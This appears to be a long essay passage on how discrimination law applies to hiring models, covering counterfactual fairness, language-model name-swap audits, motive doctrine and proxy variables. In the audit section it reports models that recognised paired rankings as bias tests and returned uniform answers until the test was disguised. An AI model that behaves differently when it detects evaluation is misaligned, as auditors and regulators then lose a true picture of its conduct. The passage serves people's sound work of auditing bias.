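Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that individuals can depart from the pattern. For example, a Catholic who rejects papal infallibility is still a Catholic. This matters for trained models because a tester can delete the maternity-leave gap from one file without changing what maternity leave means in the labour market, and the program still returns a definite score. The tester can therefore run the experiment, but the objection counts against calling the result "the effect of sex" and against concluding from a result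 of zero that there was no discrimination.

In *Supreme Confusion About Causality at the Supreme Court*, Dembroff and Kohler-Hausmann (2022) argue that the result of a but-for test depends on which alternative is used for comparison. Suppose a driver doing 65 mph in a 25 mph zone hits a child. The child would have escaped injury if the driver had been doing 25, but not if the driver had been doing 70. Tort lawyers choose 25 because the driver had a duty to keep to the limit. Dembroff and Kohler-Hausmann say that courts skip this step in discrimination cases, where courts change the claimant's status instead of the defendant's conduct and then expect the result to show whether the conduct was wrong. The two sides in *Bostock* could therefore apply the same test and disagree.

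Dembroff and Kohler-Hausmann would have a court first decide whether a practice is discriminatory, and then ask whether the claimant would have lost out without it. This makes the causal question easy in Ana's case, because she scores 7 without the penalty for maternity leave. The hard question is now whether the penalty is discriminatory. They suggest asking whether a practice acts on or reinforces harmful social meanings or a group's subordinate position, but they do not claim to have a full theory. Until someone supplies one, their approach gives a developer little to check a model against. It would also not help Ana plead her case today, because the Supreme Court still asks about the claimant's status.

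### Changing the perception or one element

The statisticians James Greiner and Donald Rubin have a way to avoid the objection, which Kohler-Hausmann sets out in detail. They study the decision-maker instead of the applicant. The treatment is the moment when a recruiter perceives the applicant's race or sex, and the researcher holds fixed whatever happened before it. Greiner and Rubin admit that this requires "a willingness to exonerate the decider from responsibility for prior events". Ana's leave is a prior event, and her employer's model never receives her sex, so under this approach the model did not discriminate against her.

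The outcome of a case can depend on the moment at which the counterfactual changes a person's race or ethnicity. In *United States v. Johnson* (2015), the Justice Department accused a North Carolina sheriff of targeting Latino drivers, and its expert analysed 20,059 traffic-stop forms. The judge found the analysis unpersuasive, partly because it did not control for factors such as drivers' behaviour towards the police. But an officer observes that behaviour after seeing the driver, so the officer's account of it may already reflect the driver's ethnicity, and controlling for it could hide discrimination. The moment is easier to specify for a program, because a log can record the step at which each input arrived.

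Greiner and Rubin also have to assume that it makes no difference how the perception arises. Researchers can test this assumption on language models, and there is evidence against it. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes an experiment by Tonneau and colleagues with 14.8 million prompts. Different cues for the same group changed the models' responses in ways that only partly overlapped, and both the size and the direction of the measured bias depended on the cue. These models seem to have no single internal representation of "perceived race" that every cue activates.

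The political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow treat race as a "bundle of sticks", such as name, neighbourhood and dialect, and propose studying one stick at a time. Kohler-Hausmann objects that removing one stick may change the effect of the others. That is plausible in society, but Ana's model has fixed weights, so deleting her gap does not change the weight for skill. The metaphor does not settle whether the gap belongs in the bundle for sex, since the man who spent a year travelling has the same 12-month gap on his CV and nobody would call it part of his sex.

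### Counterfactual fairness

Matt Kusner and colleagues turned the question about birth into a formal requirement in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017). A model satisfies it if, for every person, every outcome y and every alternative value a′ of the protected characteristic,

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a).

Here A is the protected characteristic, X the person's other features and Ŷ the model's decision. U stands for background facts about the person that A does not cause. The subscript A←a′ means setting the characteristic to a′ and working out the consequences with a causal model of the world. In words, the decision should have the same probability in the actual world as in one where the person belonged to a different group.

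To apply this to Ana, a modeller needs an equation for the gap. Suppose it is

months of gap = L × W + T,

where W is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, L is the leave she would take as a mother, and T is time away for other reasons. The modeller first works out the background facts from Ana's record: L is 12, T is 0 and her skill rating is 7. Setting W to 0 gives a gap of zero and a score of 7. Her chance of an invitation is 0 on the left side of the formula and 1 on the right, so the employer's rule fails.

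Fathers also take leave, and the modeller may be unsure how much. Ana would pass with a gap of eight months or less. If the modeller thinks there is a 90% chance that she would have stayed within that limit as a father, the right side, her probability of passing as a man, is 0.9 and the rule still fails the condition. But a modeller who assumes that sex has no influence on gaps gets 0 on both sides, so the rule satisfies the condition for the same applicant. Testing the program cannot settle which modeller is right, because they disagree about how sex affects the leave parents take.

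Counterfactual fairness counts every route by which sex affects the decision. Path-specific methods count only some of them. As a second essay in Phenomenal World (2019) explains, the modeller decides which paths are fair and keeps only the effects that travel along those. Suppose that managers also rate men one point higher than women for the same work, so that Ana as a man would have a skill rating of 8. Her result then depends on which paths the modeller calls unfair:

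| Unfair paths | Skill rating | Gap in months | Score | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only direct use of sex | 7 | 12 | 4 | Rejected |
| Sex to leave to gap | 7 | 0 | 7 | Invited |
| Sex to managers' ratings | 8 | 12 | 5 | Invited |
| Both leave and ratings | 8 | 0 | 8 | Invited |

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann retell a well-known example from the 1970s that raises the same problem. Berkeley's graduate programmes admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. The difference disappeared within departments, because women applied more often to departments with many applicants per place. Pearl counts only the direct effect of sex on admission as intentional discrimination and treats the path through choice of department separately. Someone who thinks the university should answer for which subjects attract women, or for how many places each department has, would disagree with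 Pearl while accepting the same admissions figures.

Legislators have sometimes already decided which causal paths are unfair. The EU rule on maternity leave amounts to marking Ana's leave path as unfair, while the US Pregnancy Discrimination Act does not mention leave. Modellers in Dublin and Ohio could therefore draw the same causal diagram and reach different verdicts. Both would also need the diagram to be right, since path-specific methods assume the causal graph, as *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard social science problem* (2023) points out.

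### Xiang's case for causal methods

Xiang is more hopeful, for a practical reason. Most techniques for reducing a model's bias need data on race or sex, or a proxy for it, while US courts strongly prefer decisions that ignore both characteristics. Many companies therefore avoid even measuring bias. In 2019 the federal housing department proposed a rule that would have protected housing algorithms against disparate impact claims if the algorithms used no protected characteristics or close proxies. The department dropped that language from the final rule, but Xiang worries that the law could approve biased models and forbid the methods that correct them.

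Xiang argues that causal inference could bring the two sides together because the statutes already define discrimination as a decision made "because of" a characteristic. In Xiang's example, a company finds that its managers promoted women less often than men with similar records. It models how the managers decided about men, applies that model to the women's records to estimate which women would have been promoted, and trains a new model on the corrected history. The company uses employees' sex to correct the data, but the new model can make decisions without it.

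If Ana's employer tried this, it would fit the gap penalty to men's records only. A penalty of 0.1 per month would give her 7 − 1.2 = 5.8 and an interview, while a penalty of 0.25 would change nothing for her. Either result would be hard to interpret, because men may mostly have had gaps for other reasons, such as travel or unemployment. Using only men's records removes the managers' different treatment of men and women with the same file, but not a penalty that falls on mothers because they are the ones who take leave.

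Xiang's better argument is that causal methods force people to state their assumptions. A court can then ask an expert why she held the gap fixed, and an opposing expert can show what happens if she doesn't. This at least lets a judge see the choice, though it does not answer Kohler-Hausmann, who thinks the choice is a moral one.

### What name-swap audits test

Audits that swap the name on a CV, like that of Keita and colleagues, are based on field experiments in which economists sent employers fictitious applications. An, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, had models including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o assess about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned identities. Their summary in VoxDev's *AI in hiring* reports that the models favoured women and disadvantaged Black men with identical qualifications. An audit that compared Black with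 white applicants without separating men from women could miss part of this pattern. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, found instead that models slightly favoured women and non-White candidates. They suspected that this resulted from developers' attempts to correct bias after initial training.

The race results in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* also differ by model. Each of its fourteen models gave a yes or no to 24,024 pairs of applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was distinctively Black or White. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points, compared with a gap of 1.6 points in a field experiment with large US employers. None of the later models significantly favoured White names, and nine of them favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points.

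The averages understate how often the name changed an answer. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted only the White-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 443. The difference of 510 pairs produces the 2.12-point gap, but the name changed the answer in 1,396 pairs, or 5.8% of all pairs. Every later model, including those with no significant gap, gave different answers in at least 547 pairs. An employer whose model has no average bias can therefore still face applicants for whom the name was a but-for cause. Some of these changes may have come from the particular name rather than the race it suggests, since swapping one White name for another could also change a close decision.

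*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. It used 40 pairs of names on 12 profiles in each field and sent 40,726 requests for ratings, yes-or-no decisions or rankings. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a difference between groups after correction for multiple testing. On shortlisting, the gap between Black and White names was 0.2 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero.

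That figure pools all five models. One of them, Qwen3.5-397B, had favoured Black names by about one point in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, which used different CVs and instructions. A claimant or an employer would therefore need a test of the model and prompt actually used.

The form of the test also affects the result. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed a model the same profile four times under names associated with different races, it ranked all four as equal every time. It did the same when the copies differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. When asked afterwards what such a request was for, the models called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. The researchers got usable rankings only after disguising the test by mixing profiles of different quality. In those rankings, being listed first helped a candidate by 0.11 places, which was about as large as any effect of race, or larger.

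All these audits test a narrow version of Xiang's question about perception, which is whether the model would have answered differently if the file had carried a name that people associate with another group. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), an audit with 320 first names, treats its race and gender labels as shorthand for what a name signals, not as facts about anyone. Vohra and Ravikiran call names a thin signal and warn that their results may not hold for dialect, photographs or explicit statements. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites evidence that other cues matter. In one study, models made racist decisions from dialect alone, and in another, the prose of CVs without names still revealed the applicant's group.

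Suppose Ana's employer replaces its scoring rule with a language model, which rejects her. A tester then resubmits her CV under the name Adam. If the model rejects Adam too, the employer has some evidence that the name made no difference, but no evidence about the leave, because Adam's CV still has the 12-month gap. If the model invites Adam, Ana has good evidence of but-for cause. The employer might object that a year's gap suggests childcare on a woman's CV and travel on a man's, so the two CVs were never equal. Kohler-Hausmann would agree that they were not equal, but the objection would hardly help the employer, because it means the model penalised the gap more heavily under a woman's name.

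## Reasons and motives in discrimination law

Some cases need no theory of counterfactuals, because a person wrote the protected characteristic into the program. iTutorGroup hired tutors in the United States to teach English online to students in China. According to the EEOC (2023), the company programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, which excluded more than 200 qualified applicants. HR Dive reported that one woman applied with her real birth date and was rejected immediately. About a day later, she submitted the same information with a more recent birth date, and the company offered her an interview. iTutorGroup denied the allegations but paid $365,000 to settle.

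Her second application was a but-for test. If the allegations are true, the case is also easy because somebody decided that age should count against applicants and typed in the numbers. The software was not a trained model, so nobody had to ask whether it had reasons of its own.

A reason, in this sense, is a consideration that someone acts on, and a cause need not be a reason. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) discusses the UK case of *B v A*, in which a manager dismissed a female employee after their romantic relationship broke down. She argued that she would have kept her job but for being a woman. She lost because the tribunal found that the manager's only reason was the breakdown of the relationship, and her sex was only part of the background.

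In *Distinguishing Between Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, Campbell and Smith (2022) define direct discrimination as treating someone adversely and regarding that person's protected characteristic as a reason in favour of doing so. This doesn't require dislike. An employer that excludes older tutors because it thinks children prefer young ones has a commercial aim, but it still treats age as a reason to exclude them. Lawyers use "motive" both for the consideration someone acts on and for the further aim behind it, and the two differ in several of the cases below.

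### How US courts look for a reason

The leading constitutional case, *Washington v. Davis* (1976), concerned a test quite similar to a hiring model. Applicants to the police in Washington, D.C., had to score at least 40 out of 80 on a verbal test called Test 21. The federal Civil Service Commission had developed the test, and the police department used it much as a deployer now uses a developer's model. Black applicants failed about four times as often as white applicants. The U.S. Supreme Court held that such a disparity does not by itself violate the Constitution. A claimant must prove a discriminatory purpose, although a court can infer one from all the facts, including the disparity.

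Sometimes the disparity is nearly enough to prove a discriminatory motive. The Court's example was the total or near-total absence of Black citizens from juries, which is very difficult to explain on grounds other than race. When a trained model produces the disparity, it can almost always be explained another way, by the fact that the feature predicted the outcome in the past data.

*Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977) listed kinds of evidence that judges can use to decide whether officials acted with a discriminatory purpose. A Chicago suburb had refused to rezone land for racially integrated housing for people on lower incomes. Besides the refusal's unequal effect by race, the Court considered the historical background, the events leading up to the decision, departures from the usual procedure or criteria, and what officials said at the time.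 The suburb won because its board had only applied a neutral zoning policy. For a hiring model, similar evidence of what people did and thought might include emails about which features to use, or the developer's failure to run a validation test that it normally runs.

Helen Feeney challenged a Massachusetts law that put qualified veterans ahead of everyone else for many state jobs. At the time, over 98% of the state's veterans were men. On each of 50 sample lists, at least one woman had lost her place to veterans with lower scores. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that legislators could foresee this effect but held that foresight was not enough to prove discriminatory purpose. Feeney had to show that they chose or reaffirmed the law "at least in part 'because of,' not merely 'in spite of,'" the harm to women.

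The U.S. Supreme Court also asked whether "veteran" was a disguised way of saying "man", and decided it was not, because the law disadvantaged many men too. Ana's employer could make the same argument by pointing to the man who spent a year travelling and also scored 4.

These three decisions interpret the Constitution, which binds public bodies. The Court took a similar view of disparate treatment under Title VII in *Teamsters* (1977), where it called proof of discriminatory motive "critical". Claimants seldom have emails or minutes when they start, so *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973) had already given them a method that works by elimination:

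1. The claimant shows that she belongs to a protected group, that she applied for an open job for which she was qualified, and that the employer rejected her and went on looking.
2. The employer states a legitimate reason for rejecting her.
3. The claimant tries to show that this reason is a pretext.

Percy Green, a Black mechanic and civil rights activist, lost his job at McDonnell Douglas in a round of layoffs. When he applied again, the company turned him down, citing his part in illegal protests against it. The Supreme Court said he could challenge that reason by showing that the company had kept or rehired white workers who had done comparable things. If a jury finds that an employer's stated reason is false, it may infer that the real reason was discriminatory.

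Suppose Ana gets through the first step. Her employer answers that she scored 4 and needed 5, which is true and may be all that anyone there knows about her rejection. She could show pretext if the employer had interviewed men who scored 4, but if it applied the threshold to everyone, she cannot show that it lied about its reason.

It is also hard to say when a model's decision is made. In *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court read "because of" in Title VII as requiring a look at all the reasons contributing to a decision "at the time it is made". In Ana's case, that time could be when the developer fitted the weights, when the employer adopted the model, or when the program scored her. People had reasons for fitting the model and for adopting it, but neither was a decision about Ana.

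### The argument that nobody discriminated

Suppose that iTutorGroup had trained a model on its past hiring records instead of typing in age limits, and that the model rejected the same 200 people. One could argue that this was not disparate treatment:

1. Disparate treatment requires someone to act for a forbidden reason.
2. A model has no reasons.
3. No person involved had the forbidden reason.
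4. So there was no disparate treatment.

Scholars who accept much of this argument tend to regret its consequences. In *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination* (2026), Swisher calls the doctrines of *Davis* and *Feeney* "essentially useless" for algorithms because the decision-maker is a statistical process without intent, though he adds that its developers or users may have intent. He cites *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a court dismissed claims of intentional discrimination over screening software while disparate impact claims continued. In *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*, Banks, Charles and colleagues (2026) describe a lending model that predicts default from where people shop and bank. These facts help predict default partly because of what they reveal about race, though no human decision-maker has considered race.

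Swisher wants a new statistical test for stand-ins, while Banks and colleagues want to strengthen disparate impact law, which now offers claimants less than it used to. Banks and colleagues report that a 2025 executive order told federal agencies to stop using disparate impact wherever possible, and that in June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel called the EEOC's guidance on it unconstitutional. If the four-step argument is sound, some claimants may have no practical remedy.

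### Liability without a forbidden reason

The argument's opening claim, that disparate treatment requires a forbidden reason, does not hold even throughout US law. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) describes a principle called anticlassification, under which any differential treatment based on a protected attribute is discriminatory. Under Eyer's theory of but-for cause, a forbidden reason would also be unnecessary. In *Feeney* itself, the Court said that a racial classification is presumptively invalid "regardless of purported motivation". In *Johnson Controls* (1991), a battery maker barred women who could become pregnant from jobs that exposed them to lead, to protect any children they might have. The Court held that this was disparate treatment and that the lack of a hostile motive did not make the policy neutral.

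If the retrained iTutorGroup model takes date of birth as an input and gives older applicants lower scores, a court could treat it like a written age limit without investigating anyone's motives. A language model that reads CVs is harder to classify, because the applicant's name is in the input and may change the answer, but nobody wrote a rule about names.

Ana's scoring rule has no field for sex, so anticlassification helps her less. Banks and colleagues expect the Supreme Court would not treat a model as classifying by race merely because it recreates race from other data. They cite *Hernandez v. New York* (1991), where the leading opinion called a prosecutor's reason for removing jurors race-neutral even though it could have excluded a disproportionate number of Latinos.

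UK courts go further. In the 1980s, Peter James and his wife, both 61, went to a council swimming pool in Eastleigh that was free for people of state pension age. That age was 60 for women and 65 for men, so she got in free and he paid 75p. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), the House of Lords held by three to two that this was direct sex discrimination, and that the council's wish to help people living on pensions was no defence.

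The UK Supreme Court took the same approach in 2009 in a case about JFS, a Jewish state school in London. The school gave priority to children whom the office of the Orthodox Chief Rabbi recognised as Jewish. It refused a boy whose mother had converted to Judaism under non-Orthodox rabbis. The school's motive was religious, but a majority of the judges found direct race discrimination because the test depended on the boy's descent through his mother. According to the leading judgment, this implied no moral criticism of the school. In both cases, liability depended on which criterion the defendant had applied, not on its reason for choosing it.

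### Two routes to direct discrimination

Kelly-Lyth's *Algorithmic discrimination at work* (2023) identifies two broad ways of establishing direct discrimination in UK and EU case law. One is to show that the decision-maker applied an inherently discriminatory criterion, as in *James*. This raises the question of how closely a proxy must match the protected characteristic. The other is to show that the characteristic affected the decision-maker's mental process, consciously or not. A manager who sincerely believes he judges on merit can discriminate in this way. Weerts and colleagues add that the characteristic must have significantly influenced the outcome, but need not have been the main cause.

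Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth argue in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2022) that lawyers have relied too heavily on indirect discrimination and that some common kinds of algorithmic bias are direct. Kelly-Lyth gives an example of each of two routes to direct discrimination. A model that scores an applicant lower for having attended a girls' school rather than a boys' school uses an inherently discriminatory criterion. For the mental-process route, she imagines that past recruiters favoured one group, so that this group dominates the training data and the fitted model favours its traits. The three argue that this is equivalent to implicit bias in a person and that the law must treat it as direct discrimination too.

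The argument about criteria is the stronger of the two because it does not depend on anyone's mental state. Kelly-Lyth compares the model with a paper form on which a scorer deducts five points from anyone who went to a girls' school. The employer is liable whatever the scorer was thinking, and she sees no reason to treat a program differently. On this view, a model may have no reasons, but that does not affect the employer's liability.

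The argument about mental processes requires an account of what corresponds to a mental process in a model. Weerts and colleagues, who include all three of the argument's proponents, concede that judges have approached subconscious bias intuitively, without producing a clear test that could be applied to machines. Kelly-Lyth also describes a case where it is hard to say whether there is any bias to copy. Suppose a model predicts sales from slow speech, which is more common among men, and slow speakers sell more only because clients prefer men. The prediction is accurate, but the model is in effect predicting whom clients will like. She thinks promoting people on this basis could be direct discrimination.

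Leaving aside the special rules on maternity leave, Ana would have trouble with the criterion route in the UK, because the gap penalty also applies to men who take time off to travel. Her chances with the other route depend on where the 0.25 came from. She could call the penalty an automated form of managers' bias if they had marked returning mothers down for no good reason, but not if people with long gaps did the job worse.

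It can also matter whether a statute names a wrongdoer. Kelly-Lyth points out that the EU directives provide that there "shall be no direct or indirect discrimination" without naming one. Australian law requires a "person" to discriminate, and one scholar has suggested that the law therefore doesn't cover a fully automated decision. Title VII names the employer, which is usually a company, so US courts have to decide whose reasons count as the company's even when no software is involved.

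### Does a model have reasons?

Ana's scoring rule does not regard her gap as a factor in favour of anything, in Campbell and Smith's sense, because it has no understanding of what a gap is or what a rejection does. Kelly-Lyth writes that the true reasons for an algorithm's outputs are often easier to identify than a person's, since one can examine the program and its training data. This helps claimants, but the examination finds features and weights, which are causes, and calling them reasons assumes the point in dispute.

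The denial is less obvious for a language model, which might write that a year's absence suggests a lack of commitment and then reject Ana. If a recruiter had written that sentence, her lawyer would treat it as evidence of the recruiter's reason. Researchers can test whether the model's sentence has anything to do with the rejection. Some theorists would attribute intentions to a system because of how it functions. Even if those theorists are right, a court would need a rule that makes the model's reason count as the employer's.

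### Keeping a model after learning of its disparity

The claim that no person had the forbidden reason will be false in some cases. A developer who added the gap feature to keep mothers out would be using the model as a tool, as iTutorGroup allegedly used its software. The managers whose ratings went into the training data may also have been prejudiced, but they were rating other women years earlier and made no decision about Ana.

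A more common case may be an employer that learns of a disparity and keeps using the model. *Feeney* covers a decision-maker who "selected or reaffirmed" a course of action, so a court can look beyond the day the employer adopted the model. Suppose that in January a consultant tells Ana's employer that it invites women at 60% of the rate for men. The employer keeps the model, which rejects Ana in March.

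Under *Feeney*, knowing about a disparity is not enough to show discriminatory purpose. An employer that kept the model because replacing it would have been expensive acted in spite of the disparity. It would have acted because of the disparity if a director liked the model for producing fewer employees who might take maternity leave. Most employers will not have stated such reasons openly, so a court would have to infer their purpose.

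The Court accepted in *Feeney* that an inevitable effect on women can support a strong inference that lawmakers wanted it. The inference failed there because Massachusetts could hardly favour veterans without favouring men. An employer using a hiring model has a weaker excuse, because it can often refit the model to remove the gap or buy a different model. If the consultant had offered an equally accurate model with no disparity, at no extra cost, and the employer had refused it without explanation, a wish to hire fewer women would become a plausible reason for the refusal. It would be much less plausible if the alternative had been worse at picking good employees.

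One could also ask whether the employer would have kept a model that reduced men's invitations by the same amount. The employer's records might show this. If it had dropped an earlier model within two weeks because too few men were getting interviews, Ana would have a comparison like the one the Court suggested to Percy Green, but between models instead of workers.

Many companies already avoid measuring bias, as Xiang notes, and the *Feeney* test gives them another incentive to do so. An employer that never compares men's and women's results can't reaffirm its model while knowing of a disparity between them.

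### In defence of the motive requirement

In *Davis*, the Court reasoned that if everyone who failed Test 21, Black and white, had sued and claimed that a test of verbal skill denied them equal protection, they would almost certainly have lost. The Court had difficulty seeing how the same test became racially discriminatory merely because a greater proportion of Black applicants failed. It also worried about how far a rule against unequal effects alone would reach. Taxes, licensing rules and welfare programmes affect groups differently because income and schooling differ between groups, so a court could use the rule to question nearly all of these laws.

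A finding of disparate treatment also implies blame. Since 1991, Title VII claimants have been able to win compensatory and punitive damages for intentional discrimination but not for disparate impact. An employer that bought a model in good faith and missed the effect of the gap penalty is less blameworthy than a manager who throws away women's CVs. If the law called both intentional discriminators, people would learn less from the finding about what either had done. The good-faith employer could also no longer defend itself by proving that gaps predict poor work, because business necessity is no defence to disparate treatment.

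These are good arguments for keeping the two kinds of claim separate, but not for leaving Ana without either. The Court in *Davis* did not assume that result, since it contrasted its constitutional rule with Title VII, which already let claimants challenge an employer's practice for its effects. Each time the government retreats from disparate impact, the motive requirement therefore becomes harder to defend. The UK courts avoid the problem about blame by imposing liability without blame, as they did with JFS. The drawback is that a well-meaning school or council can lose without a chance to justify its rule.

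The motive requirement also can let a company escape liability by changing its method while keeping the result. A company that types in an age limit has plainly acted on age. Suppose it instead trains a model on past decisions by managers who applied the same limit by hand, leaving out date of birth but keeping year of graduation. The model may reject mostly the same people, though by then perhaps nobody at the company has thought about their age.

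## Proxy variables

A company that deletes date of birth from its hiring data but keeps year of graduation has removed little information about age, because anyone who knows when a person left college can guess her age to within a few years. In everyday language, year of graduation is a proxy for age. Deleting it too would help less than one might expect, because other features also carry information about age, some of them only in combination. Lawyers and computer scientists broadly agree on this, but they disagree about which of these features to call proxies and what a court should do about them.

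### What remains after deletion

Suppose an employer has records of 600 past employees, 300 men and 300 women, who all did equally good work, but their managers rated the women one point lower. A developer leaves sex out of the data and fits a model that predicts ratings from whether someone went to Hill School and whether they finished school before 2000. Hill admitted only girls until 2000.

| School and year of leaving | Men | Women | Points the model takes off |
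| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hill, before 2000 | 0 | 40 | 1.00 |
| Hill, 2000 or later | 100 | 60 | 0.38 |
| Another school, before 2000 | 100 | 60 | 0.38 |
| Another school, 2000 or later | 100 | 140 | 0.58 |

Neither feature alone helps predict a person's sex. Women make up half of the people from Hill, half of those from other schools, half of the older group and half of the younger group, so a developer who checked one feature at a time would find nothing wrong. But the two features together identify 40 women with certainty and change the odds for everyone else.

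The most accurate prediction for each group is its average rating, so the model subtracts a fraction of a point equal to the share of women in the group. Women lose 0.56 points on average and men lose 0.44. With two harmless-looking features, the model restores a ninth of the managers' one-point bias, and it can restore more with each further feature that helps to separate men from women.

Whether a model can use the combination also depends on the type of model. A rule like Ana's, with a separate weight for each feature, would give both features a weight of zero here because it cannot represent the combination. A decision tree, which sorts people into groups through a series of questions, can represent it. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) makes the same point with a trait that equals the product of two features, which a program that only adds up weighted features could not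 easily reconstruct.

Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, argue that a program will almost inevitably reconstruct a forbidden trait from other data when the trait helps to predict the outcome and no permitted feature captures the same information more directly. If a life insurer removes genetic test results and an obvious proxy for them, family history, the program may recover some of the same information from less obvious proxies, such as customers' spending or television habits.

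Better data can sometimes prevent this. Weerts and colleagues give the example of car insurance, where women make fewer claims because they tend to drive more safely. A model with no data on driving may use part-time work as a proxy for sex, but this would improve its predictions much less if it had GPS records of how each customer drives. In the earlier example of the employer, better data on people's work would not help, because the model is predicting the managers' ratings, which are biased.

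### Four definitions and Ana's gap

Some writers call any feature that correlates with a protected characteristic a proxy for it. Suppose Ana's model was trained on the records of 100 men and 100 women, and that 10 of the men and 30 of the women had a 12-month gap while the rest had no gap. Three quarters of the people with gaps were women, so the gap is a proxy for sex under this definition.

Tschantz notes that most features have at least a weak correlation with something like race, and that the strength of the correlation depends on the population. A feature might correlate with race in the United States as a whole but not in Georgia, and yet correlate strongly in Atlanta. He also gives the example of a genetic test for the sickle-cell allele. The result correlates with race, but a doctor who uses it to predict sickle-cell anaemia is looking at the cause of the disease, so it would be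 odd to accuse her of using a proxy for race.

Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, require a strong association with the trait and an influence on the output. The association has to run in both directions. X is a perfect proxy for a trait Z if there are functions f and g such that, for everyone in the population,

Z = f(X) and X = g(Z).

Under the strict definition, a feature is a proxy for a trait if one can work out each from the other. A graded version allows for weaker associations. An input X influences the output if changing X changes the output for some fixed values of the other inputs.

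Datta and colleagues illustrate this with a bank that lends by ZIP code in a place with two mostly white areas and two mostly Black ones. If the bank lends only in the white areas, it is using ZIP code as a proxy for race. If it lends in one white area and one Black area, ZIP code still affects who gets a loan but doesn't separate people by race. Another bank favours the white areas, then offsets the disparity by also offering loans to people who have shown little interest in borrowing. Its offers no longer correlate with race, but one step in its program still sorts people by race and acts on the result. Datta and colleagues therefore look for such steps in the code instead of comparing outcomes. They leave people to judge whether a particular use of a proxy is acceptable.

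Removing Ana's gap raises her score, so the gap influences it. But having a gap is only weakly associated with sex. Guessing that everyone with a gap is a woman and everyone without one is a man would be correct for 120 of the 200 people, compared with about 100 for a coin toss. Knowing someone's sex doesn't change the best guess about whether they have a gap, because most women and most men have none.

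Datta and colleagues require a proxy and a trait to predict each other because, with enough features, a model's combined inputs will predict almost any trait, and a one-way test would flag most trained models. But the requirement has a strange result for women's colleges. Almost everyone who went to one is a woman, but most women went elsewhere, so attendance counts as only a weak proxy for sex.

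Prince and Schwarcz focus on why the feature is useful. In their example, a life insurer's model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have better access to genetic tests for cancer risk. Membership predicts claims because members are more likely to come from families with that risk. If the insurer added each customer's genetic risk to the model, membership would probably stop helping to predict claims, so it is a proxy for genetic information. Adding race instead would probably make no difference, so membership is not a proxy for race, even if mostly Black customers pay the higher prices.

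Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, describes a bank that predicts default from changes of surname and the number of joint accounts. Both lose all their predictive power once a statistician adds marital status, which the bank is not allowed to use. The same happens with Hill School, because school and year predict nothing more about the ratings once the model has each person's sex.

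Ana's case is less clear, because the answer depends on why people with gaps got lower ratings. If they did worse work, men and women alike, adding sex to the model would leave the penalty at 0.25 a month, and the gap would not be a proxy. Suppose instead that managers took 4 points off each of the 30 women, who had all been on maternity leave, and nothing off the 10 men. The 40 people with gaps then lost 120 points, an average of 3 points each, which over 12 months is the same 0.25 a month.

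If the developer adds sex as a feature with its own weight, the penalty for a gap falls only from 3 points to 2.8. By this test the gap is hardly a proxy for sex, although the managers penalised only women. If the developer adds maternity leave instead, the penalty for the gap drops to zero, so the gap is a proxy for maternity leave, which UK and EU law expressly protect. The original model also penalises Ana slightly less than the managers would have, but it penalises men who went travelling, which the managers did not do.

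Under the fourth definition, a feature is a proxy only if somebody chose it in order to disadvantage a group. Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, finds this view in *Feeney*, the case about preferences for veterans. She points out that trained models would then contain almost no proxies, since the program finds the useful features by itself. Ana's gap would be a proxy only if someone had added or kept it to exclude mothers.

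The definitions give different answers for the same features:

| Feature and trait | Correlated | Two-way association and influence | Useful because of the trait | Chosen to disadvantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Membership of the Facebook group, for genetic risk | Yes | Weak, since most people at risk are not members | Yes | No |
| ZIP code in lending, for race | Yes | Strong where housing is segregated | In part at most | Only if the lender meant to exclude a group |
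| A women's college, for sex | Yes | Weak | Yes, if managers underrated women | Not if the program found it |
| Ana's gap, for sex | Yes | Weak | Hardly, but yes for maternity leave | Not on the known facts |

ZIP code is the most disputed of these proxies. Hellman objects that Prince and Schwarcz's definition misses a lender whose model excludes Black and Latino neighbourhoods without anyone intending it. She reads the definition as requiring that a feature be useful only because of its link to the protected trait, and ZIP code also predicts repayment through wealth and income. Their definition says "at least in part", which would cover a ZIP code that owes some of its predictive power to race. But that wording would also cover a great many other features in a large model, because they will owe some small part of their usefulness to race or sex.

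### Hellman's way of choosing

Tschantz concludes that no single definition of "proxy" is correct and that the term covers a cluster of related worries. Hellman agrees that all the definitions describe ways people use the word, but she thinks the useful question is when the law should treat a decision based on a feature as if it were based on the protected trait. Anyone who uses a proxy in this sense has to meet the same heavy burden of justification as for using the trait itself, but the use is not necessarily wrong.

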